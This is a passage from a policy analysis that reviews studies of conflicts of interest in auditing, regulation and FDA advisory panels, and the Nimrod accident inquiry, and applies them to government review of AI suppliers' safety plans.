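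Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to file a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited the plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The written rules for auditors looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing a false report.

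The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The regulator did little more than formally review the reports. Plants that reported a payment said they had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. FedRAMP's proposal that suppliers disclose what they spend on assessors could expose the same problem, because even someone who can't judge a report can see that a fee below the cost of testing is a warning sign.

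The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
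| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | A higher or lower fee, from 2010 |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, called back-checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks and set fees by accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees because the lower fees offset the higher ones.

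Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules without warning the auditors, and found that the ordinary reports understated pollution. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, 29 percentage points lower than the share in the auditors' reports.

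About 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Accurate readings could also cluster just below the limit if plants cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were. But the back-checks would then have shown the same cluster, and they didn't. An outsider who saw AI test results cluster just below the danger thresholds in developers' safety plans would have good reason to ask for a retest.

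The new rules made auditors 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report that a reading complied, a drop of about 80%. Some false reporting continued. At plants under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with only 14% of back-check readings.

Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, so the researchers looked at firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The gap between their readings and back-checks of the same plants was also smaller under the new rules, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Because the firms had the same staff and certification in both settings, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors can be relied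 on to act ethically whoever pays them.

### Cleaner plants, and who had to fear an honest report

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

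The improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe action from the regulator after an honest audit. The regulator warned of closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold. This fits the earlier argument that suppliers take care when care changes their chance of approval. It also suggests that honest testing by the Commerce Department's AI testing center would change developers' behavior less than it could, because no one has a legal duty to act on the results.

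Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules didn't change that. The researchers suspect that the plants that didn't file under the old rules included some especially dirty ones. Similarly, better review of submitted safety plans won't reveal much about an AI supplier that doesn't submit one.

### Four changes at once

Nobody knows which part of the new system caused the results, because every plant under the new rules received all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

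They also argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who earns more but expects no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. With back-checks alone, plants can still look for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency would bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor who is paid less than the measurements cost still has a reason to skip them.

Two findings provide some evidence about the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when pay for accuracy began in 2010. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomize it, and something else may have changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such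 plants, presumably because they realized that checks could happen there too.

Advocates of pooling payment for AI assessors can therefore cite Gujarat's results only if their proposals also assign the assessors and check their work. A law that pooled the money but let developers choose who received it would be untested. The full package was not especially expensive, at about $1,300 per plant including the cost of cleaning up. The researchers estimated the benefits at $7,300, though they call the numbers far from definitive.

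Payment also appears to affect reviewers outside Gujarat, including in the much more sophisticated credit rating industry. Duflo and colleagues cite a non-experimental study by Strobl and Xia that compared two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

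The back-check would be the hardest part of the package to copy for AI. A pollution reading has a true value, and a second team can measure it ten days later with the same equipment. Some AI tests are similar, since a second laboratory can run the same prompts on the same version of a model. But whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgment, so a second reviewer's disagreement with the first doesn't by itself show who is right.

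Assignment would also need adjustment, because an assessor may take months to understand a complicated model. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an assigned financial auditor in place for more than a year when learning a client's books is expensive. An AI assessor could likewise stay with a developer for several releases. But a longer stay would give the two more time to collude, and the experiment was too short to measure that risk. The researchers also warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

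The pollution board also wanted accurate reports and helped design the experiment. A government that certifies its own supplier and runs the pool might choose back-checkers who also want to finish quickly, and nothing in the new rules would prevent that.

### Taking a side without a financial reason

An auditor who invents a pollution reading presumably knows it is false, but reviewers of safety plans more often have to interpret ambiguous evidence, and they can misjudge it in good faith. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on such misjudgments.

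In the first experiment, 139 auditors at a large accounting firm read five cases to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, a little over a third of a standard deviation, but the roles were imaginary and carried no payment.

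The setting may have made these auditors unusually careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The researchers also chose accounts that stretched the rules, which helps explain the low approval rates. The effect could be larger or smaller in an ordinary audit.

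The second experiment tested whether people could set aside their side's interests when they had a reason to. The researchers divided 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent advising each of them. All four read the same information. Afterwards the agents gave the researchers a valuation that their clients never saw, and earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had estimated. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

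The agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. An official who sincerely says that the agency's need for a product did not influence the review could be making the same mistake.

Some of these agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some a chance of future business from the client. The payment scheme made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even the agents on a flat fee, whose pay was the most like a civil servant's fixed salary, leaned toward their clients. But the 56 agents were split among three payment schemes and two sides, which left about nine in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of payment. It is better evidence that taking a side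 is enough to bias someone than that payment does not matter.

Payment did affect the agents' public advice. Only 17% of those who hoped for future business simply endorsed their client's valuation, compared with about half of the others. Most of the revisions they suggested would have made the client's position more extreme. A vendor-paid assessor who wants repeat work may likewise help the supplier strengthen its case instead of just signing whatever it submits.

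In the third experiment, the researchers paid all the agents a flat fee and had some of them chat with their clients about their home towns and hobbies, while others never met their clients. Sellers' agents again gave much higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The agents who never met their clients favored them by $1.4 million on average and the rest by $3.5 million, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. This weakly supports putting reviewers in a different building from the buyers, and it suggests that distance alone might leave some bias if the reviewers still think of the buyers as their clients.

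These experiments suggest that a flat salary, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory favors, would not make a reviewer neutral inside an agency that wants the product. The reviewer also needs to work for someone who doesn't mind if they refuse to certify the plan.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Researchers have trouble telling from real trials whether a side influences its experts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that prosecutors and defense lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, so differences in testimony might reflect only the lawyers' choices. Daniel Murrie of the University of Virginia and his colleagues used deception to remove the lawyers' choice of expert.

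Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The experts scored each offender on two standard scales that measure the risk of further crime. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with the largest difference being 0.85 standard deviations. At that difference, if the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time.

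Murrie said the team was "surprised by how easy it was" to find the effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The scales were well-researched and commonly used, yet they left experts enough discretion for a bias to show. This weakens the case for relying on a fixed list of tests. A rule for AI reviewers would have to specify how to score doubtful evidence as well as which tests to run.

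A supplier that picks its own assessor can choose someone sympathetic, and the assessor may start to take the supplier's side once chosen. Random assignment prevents the first problem and should reduce the second if the assessor no longer thinks of the supplier as its client.

In Gujarat, new incentives made the same firms far more truthful, whereas in the valuation experiment, agents who could earn more by being accurate remained biased. This is probably because the two groups were making different kinds of mistakes. An auditor who has been skipping measurements can start taking them once someone pays for the work and checks it, but an agent who sincerely believes a biased valuation doesn't know what to correct. Back-checks and pay for accuracy are therefore most promising for the parts of a safety plan that a second team can test. For the parts that depend on judgment, it would be safer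 to choose a reviewer who has never been on either side.

### Does it help to declare the conflict?

A cheaper remedy is to keep the conflicted reviewer and disclose the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Their experiment, which Cain described in detail in his dissertation, used 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for an accurate guess of its value. Other students examined the jar closely and advised them.

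Advisors who also earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested $16.48 on average, slightly below the true value. Advisors who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested $20.16 if the estimator didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if a note in large, bold type disclosed it. Relative to the first group's advice, disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from $3.68 to $7.68.

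Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisors may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and they may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Listeners generally discount too little. In another study in the dissertation, Cain and Moore showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low for quantities such as the population of the United States, then asked the students for their own answers. They warned some students that the figure came from a person who wanted a high answer. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

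Later results are mixed. A direct replication of the same team's follow-up experiment on house prices again found that advisors gave more biased advice after disclosure, but found little or no effect on the people they advised. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can also reduce bias. Disclosure reminds advisors of what they think their profession expects, so it reduces bias when they believe the norm is to put clients first and increases it when they believe the norm is to put themselves first.

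Two other experiments favor disclosure more clearly. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when advisors could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that bad advice in these experiments was too obviously a lie. The advisors knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many still gave answers outside it. Church and Kuang also acknowledge as a limitation that listeners who chose to punish bad advice always succeeded.

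Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection applies well to safety plans, because a reviewer who gives a supplier the benefit of the doubt on thin evidence has rarely said anything provably false. By the same reasoning, disclosure may be more useful where a back-check can later catch a false statement, such as a claim that a model passed a particular test.

Studies outside the laboratory also suggest that disclosure helps modestly at most. Maderer (2019), in *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*, reports that telling reviewers about authors' financial interests did not change their recommendations, although editors often rely on reviewers to discount research by authors with such interests. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, mailed patients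 information about their doctors' ties to industry. The patients learned something from it, but the researchers concluded that disclosure could not be relied on to make patients allow for a doctor's possible bias.

Disclosure laws have had varied effects on doctors and drug companies. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug. A 2012 federal law hardly changed companies' average payments to doctors but led to larger payments to fewer of them. Publicity may sometimes change the behavior of the people it exposes, even if the audience doesn't know how to use the information.

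An agency that certifies its own AI supplier's safety plan could state on the certificate that its staff use the product. Other agencies should want to know this, but they would have to guess how much the conflict of interest had affected the verdict. The experiments suggest that they would make too little allowance for it, and that the certifier might feel freer to approve a doubtful plan after disclosing the conflict.

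### What nobody randomized

None of these experiments tested reviewers who needed the product they were reviewing. The participants' incentives came from a paying client, an assigned side or a small cash prize. An agency's need for a product lasts for years, so it could bias judgment more than an hour in a laboratory does. It could also bias judgment less, because the agency suffers if the product fails. The experiments make a bias toward approval plausible, but they don't measure how large it would be in an agency that buys what it certifies.

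A government could run the missing experiment without putting a dangerous system into service. It could plant serious flaws in some safety plans, then randomly assign flawed and sound plans to equally qualified reviewers, some in offices waiting for the product and others in offices with no use for it. Because the organizers would know which plans were flawed, they could count how many flawed plans each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected. They could then repeat the comparison with a product already in use to measure how much lock-in adds to any difference between the groups.

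## Statistical studies of public bodies that judge their own interests

Records of real decisions partly substitute for that experiment. Regulators have policed thousands of power plants and rated thousands of banks, under pressures that lasted for years. But nobody assigned the regulators' conflicts of interest at random. An official with a stake in the outcome may also handle harder cases or have fewer staff, so researchers have looked for comparisons in which such differences matter less.

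### When the violator is another public body

In the United States, governments and private companies both own power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and the same environmental laws apply to both kinds of owner. Konisky and Teodoro used this overlap to test whether regulators are more lenient with fellow public bodies. Their air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and their drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for the state, the year, the type of facility, earlier violations, and the income and poverty of the surrounding county.

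| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Unlikely |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Unlikely |
| Health violations of water rules | 14% more | Unlikely |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Unlikely |
| Any sanction for an air violation | Almost no difference | Easily |
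| Fine for an air violation | 5 percentage points (about 20%) less likely | Unlikely |
| Formal action on a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | Quite possibly |

The evidence fairly consistently shows that public facilities break the rules more often than private ones, but only one of the three differences in enforcement is clear. Regulators sanctioned public and private violators of the air rules about equally often, but were less likely to fine the public ones. A safety plan reviewer who acted similarly would record the flaw and demand a repair, but avoid any step that would burden the agency heavily. FedRAMP's conditional authorization of GCC High looked a lot like this.

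Konisky and Teodoro also count the water result as evidence of leniency. They argue that they did not have to generalize from a sample because their data include virtually every recorded violation. This argument is weak, because even a complete record is affected by chance. If ownership made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time.

Even so, this is the closest we have to statistical evidence on institutional conflict. Officials in the data could have a reason to be lenient without owning shares or expecting a job offer. Konisky and Teodoro argue that punishing a public agency is harder for a regulator than punishing a private firm, because the agency is more likely to win an appeal to the courts or the legislature. The regulator may also depend on the agency's services or think of its managers as colleagues. A reviewer who rejects the safety plan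 for a product that another agency uses faces the same difficulties.

The regulators were usually more separate from the public facilities than a reviewer is from a buyer in the same agency. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and about 95% of the public water utilities, while state agencies, which had different budgets and superiors, did much of the enforcement. The conflict should be stronger when one agency head is responsible for both the product and the review, though the study doesn't measure how much stronger.

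The difference in fines could also have innocent explanations. The law may limit what a regulator can demand from a public body, and a fine on a city's water utility is ultimately paid by the same people the law is meant to protect, so even a regulator with no stake might choose a repair order instead. Public hospitals may serve poorer patients and have less money for equipment, which county averages capture only roughly. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air comparison from power plants and hospitals to all kinds of large facilities, the public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

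There may also be a bias in the other direction: if lenient regulators fail to record some violations at public facilities, the true gap in compliance would be larger than the table suggests. An earlier analysis of water utilities by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its results contain several differences by ownership and, allowing for the methods, broadly agree with their own. That dispute is about who breaks the rules, so it doesn't settle whether regulators punish public bodies less.

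### Two supervisors for the same bank

FedRAMP had two routes to approval, through a buying agency or through the joint board. Comparing the later security records of products from each route might not show whether the agencies were more lenient, because nobody assigned the products to a route, and vendors with weaker products may have chosen the one where they expected an easier review. The comparison would then mix differences in product quality with differences in the reviewers' strictness.

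US banking law avoids this problem for many banks that hold a state charter. A state supervisor and a federal one take turns examining the bank every 12 or 18 months, and both apply the same rules. Each examination produces a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same bank in examinations from 1996 through 2010.

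If a bank is slowly getting worse, its rating should fall whether federal or state supervisors examine it. If the rating falls after federal examinations and recovers after state ones, the bank's condition is an unlikely reason, because it would have to worsen and improve in step with the examination schedule. That could happen to one bank by coincidence, but across many banks the coincidences should cancel out. Since the law fixes the schedule, a bank also can't arrange for the more lenient supervisor to come in a bad year.

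Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) made 65% of the downgrades among banks whose supervision it shared with the states. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits when they were under federal supervision.

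This does not prove that the federal supervisors were right, because they could have been too strict. Better evidence comes from what happened to the banks afterwards. In the 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that the more lenient a state supervisor had been toward a bank, the more likely that bank was to become severely distressed. States with more lenient supervision also had more bank failures. A weak local economy might explain some of this, since it could make supervisors reluctant to act and also make banks fail. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if federal supervisors were merely too strict.

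The leniency is better established than its cause. An early working paper attributed it partly to industry influence over the regulators. The 2013 version instead attributes it to differences in how much supervisors care about the local economy and in how much staff and money they have. It finds no support for corruption as an explanation, including the possibility that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

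Concern for the local economy is an institutional conflict, similar to an agency's wish to keep a product it uses, but a shortage of examiners is not a conflict of interest. If a buying agency approved more safety plans than an independent laboratory did, the reason could be its need for the products or a lack of specialists. Moving the review elsewhere would fix the first problem, but more funding might be enough to fix the second.

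State regulators disputed some of the data and, American Banker reported, were especially unhappy about who had done the study. Two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the federal supervisors that the results favor. The objection is reasonable, and this research raises the same concern about the states. Because the legal schedule determined which supervisor examined which bank, the authors' own interests could have had only a limited effect on the results.

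Rotation is only a partial remedy. Every bank eventually faces a tough supervisor, but a problem that the state misses can wait a year or more for the next federal visit. Agarwal and colleagues warn that inconsistent supervision delays corrective action and imposes costs on banks, which have to adjust to a different standard each time. An independent laboratory and the agency that buys a model could also take turns reviewing the model's successive releases. Comparing their judgments would be less precise than comparing those of bank supervisors, since a new release may behave very differently from the last one. Having both review the same release would avoid that problem but cost more.

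### What recusal would have changed at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a panel of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. Panel members disclose their financial ties to the companies affected, and meeting transcripts record each member's vote. Researchers can therefore estimate how recusal would have affected the panel's votes, at least for personal conflicts.

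*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of drug committees from 2001 through 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one panel member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but only about 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal. For the 76 meetings about specific drugs that had a yes-or-no vote they could analyze, the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members.

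At 43 meetings, at least one person with a conflict of interest voted. Excluding those votes would have made the count less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favorable at 8, and no different at 4. At the 31 meetings, the count would typically have changed by about three votes. But the majority would not have switched sides at any meeting, partly because many votes were unanimous or nearly so.

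The recount does not prove that the FDA's conflict-of-interest rules were working, although the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the agency's supporters took it as proof. It removes a member's vote but not the effect of what that member said to colleagues before they voted. It also provides little evidence about close votes. At a 2005 meeting outside the sample, a panel considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had been paid consultants for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, while the others cast 56%. Without the consultants' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

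Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for a drug than members at the same meeting without one. For members with ties to a competitor of the company under review, the figure was 20%, which is odd if people vote for their own financial benefit. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally favorable attitude to the industry. They found no clear effect of ties to the company under review, but they had only 11 usable meetings on that question, far too few to rule out an effect.

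*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) re-examines the question using 15,739 individual votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 through 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, members with ties only to the applicant had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on an advisory board for the applicant alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member with no ties had a 60% chance of voting yes, these figures would imply a chance of about 69% for a member with ties only to the applicant and about 88% for one on the applicant's advisory board.

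Members with ties to both the applicant and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that these members may have depended less on any single company, or may have been different kinds of people, perhaps more expert or more skeptical. If dependence is the reason, an agency with several AI suppliers might judge each of them more fairly than an agency with only one. If the members were different to begin with, the result can't be applied to agencies. The data can't separate the two explanations because the ties weren't randomly assigned.

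A later review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Those with financial ties had between 3 and 6 times the odds of giving favorable testimony. These speakers have no vote, so recusal doesn't apply to them, but the panel still hears them. Companies can choose which speakers to fly in, so the higher odds partly reflect the selection of people who already held favorable views rather than financial ties changing anyone's mind.

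These results support a recusal rule that focuses on strong, exclusive ties, so that someone who advises only one AI developer does not review that developer's safety plan. A rule that treated all past contact with the industry as equally serious would lose expertise and might remove little bias. Lurie and colleagues noted that 7 of the 16 committees kept conflicts to at most 20% of appearances, so finding enough unconflicted experts was possible for some subjects. It might be harder in AI, where the developers employ many of the people who understand their newest models.

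Recusal also depends on knowing about the conflict. The FDA relies on a form that committee members fill out themselves, and GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) calls for more transparency about how the agency decides who has a conflict. Ties can also be indirect, and Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to panel members who are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund.

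Even a panel with no conflicts only advises the agency, which makes the decision. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the FDA followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA favored approval more often than the advisers did. It usually did not reconvene the panel before approving a drug that the panel had voted against. The FDA may have had good reasons, such as new data, and it was not buying the drugs. But a buying agency could also recuse every conflicted adviser and still approve a plan that the remaining advisers had rejected.

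### Agencies with two missions

Buying a product and certifying it are two missions, and critics have often blamed regulatory failures on the combination of missions in one agency. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, for example, they pointed out that the Minerals Management Service had regulated offshore drilling while leasing tracts to oil companies and collecting revenue from them. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) tested whether agencies that combine missions perform worse.

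Carrigan used scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. For each of 144 agencies, he averaged the part of the scores that measured results, weighting programs by size. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with another mission averaged 48 out of 100, the 95 that did not regulate averaged 56, and the 11 that only regulated averaged 63. The agencies with combined missions therefore scored about 24% lower than the other regulators and 15% lower than the non-regulators. The Cato Institute's review of the book gives these shortfalls as 32% and 17%, but those figures are how much higher the other groups scored. After Carrigan allowed for an agency's funding and political leanings, combining missions was still associated with a score about 9.5 points lower.

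This only partly supports the critics. If agencies had neglected regulation to pursue the other mission, their regulatory programs should have scored worse than their other programs, but the two kinds scored almost the same, 49 and 48. Both missions seem to have suffered. The simplest prediction of the models of competing tasks is instead that effort moves from work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure.

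Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies. An agency is in that position when it buys an AI system and also certifies the supplier's safety plan. Its purchasing staff want a good working relationship with the supplier, while its reviewers have to look for reasons to refuse the plan.

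The scores are the main weakness of this evidence. A Republican administration was grading its own agencies, and those with more conservative reputations did noticeably better. The scores also measure how far programs met their goals, not how strictly they regulated, so an agency whose goal was speed could score well by approving plans quickly. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect on that group's average. Congress may also combine missions in agencies whose work is difficult anyway, in which case separating the missions would raise performance by much less than 9.5 points.

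Carrigan doubts that breaking up an agency after a disaster will necessarily help. The Minerals Management Service itself came from an earlier split, which Interior Secretary James Watt made in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had struggled to collect royalties alongside its scientific work. Politicians, auditors and the press approved. Congress almost abolished the agency in the 1990s, and bringing in revenue from offshore leases helped it survive. Politicians were still praising it shortly before the spill, and afterwards the government split it into three.

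On this account, the pressure for revenue came from Congress and the agency's own leaders, so a separate safety office might have faced some of it too. Separation can also make related work harder to coordinate. Carrigan concludes that keeping competing missions in one agency is sometimes better than separating them, even though such agencies perform worse on average.

### Few AI reviews and no answer key

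As in the experiments, none of these officials was waiting to use what they judged. State bank supervisors cared about local lending, and some FDA advisers had income from drug companies, but neither group would have lost a tool it used every day by saying no. The size of the effect in each study is therefore weak evidence of how biased a government buying AI would be.

There are also too few AI reviews for this kind of study. Suppose reviewers with no stake approve 80% of safety plans and reviewers who are waiting for the product approve 90%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 200 reviews from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Commerce Department's AI testing center had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026 and has since stopped publishing its assessments.

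Researchers would need more reviews to study, and also a way to find out which verdicts were wrong. Banks fail often enough to show that a lenient rating was a mistake, and pollution inspectors can record violations. Neither accidents nor approval rates reliably show whether a verdict on an AI safety plan was wrong.

Serious flaws found by a second laboratory after approval should be more common than accidents, so they would be a better measure. To use them, an agency would have to record each reviewer's recommendation before the final decision, whether the reviewer's own office used the product, and what later tests found. An inspector general could compare the results even if the plans were classified. The FDA studies were possible because panel members vote individually and in public. Lurie, testifying for the consumer group CSPI (2024), urged the FDA to keep holding those votes.

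## Accident investigations in defence, spaceflight, nuclear sites and aviation

Unlike the FDA's advisers, safety reviewers in a defense ministry or a space agency rarely vote in public. But after an accident, investigators can question the reviewers and read their files. They can often find out who knew about a flaw, when they knew, and why the approval went ahead. Congressional staff who investigated the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, received about 600,000 pages of records.

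Accident investigators study failures, so their reports can't show how often any kind of review fails. Suppose buyers approve the safety plans for 1,000 projects and 2 end in disaster, while a separate reviewer approves the plans for 10 projects and none does. Both inquiries will find that the buyer had approved the plan. But if both kinds of review failed once in 500 projects, there would be a 98% chance of no disaster among the 10, so the inquiries could not show that separate review was safer.

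| Case | Who bought | Who approved | Who else checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod XV230 | UK Ministry of Defence | The ministry's Nimrod project team | QinetiQ, as independent adviser |
| Boeing Starliner | NASA | NASA | A safety panel that advises NASA |
| US nuclear weapons sites | Energy Department | Energy Department | A board that can advise but not order |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Airlines | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |

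The 737 MAX case is evidence only about delegation, because the FAA was not buying the aircraft. The nuclear case, which does not involve an accident, shows what happened to an outside adviser when the agency it advises became less cooperative.

### Nimrod: a project team accepts its contractor's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. A military board of inquiry reported on the probable cause, and a broader review followed in late 2007 under Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer. He spent about 20 months on it and interviewed hundreds of witnesses, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. His terms of reference, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, included how safety cases are compiled. A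 safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

The defense contractor BAE Systems drew up the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft with the ministry's Nimrod project team. That team also managed the aircraft, dealt with its contractors and accepted the finished safety case. The technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He added that it was riddled with errors and missed the key dangers, in a passage quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* page.

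Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganization in the ministry, which had made airworthiness a lower priority.

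The project team had an institutional conflict of interest, since the air force was already using the Nimrod and refusing approval could have grounded it. But the findings suggest complacency more than a wish to keep the aircraft flying at any risk. A reviewer with no stake in the aircraft might also have trusted its 30-year record. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with an AI model that has worked for a year without visible trouble, especially if the danger is rare.

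QinetiQ's part in the case suggests that an outside adviser does not always fix the problem. It had not written the safety case and did not depend on BAE Systems for the job, but it let the work through. An independent adviser still has to check the work, and a customer that regards the exercise as paperwork is unlikely to complain if the adviser doesn't.

Haddon-Cave's review was less separate from the ministry than its reputation suggests. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that it had no statutory powers, met on ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff. He still thought that its conclusions, and its naming of individuals, left no doubt about its independence. Haddon-Cave had a legal career outside the ministry and was not responsible for keeping aircraft in service, which probably mattered more than where he worked.

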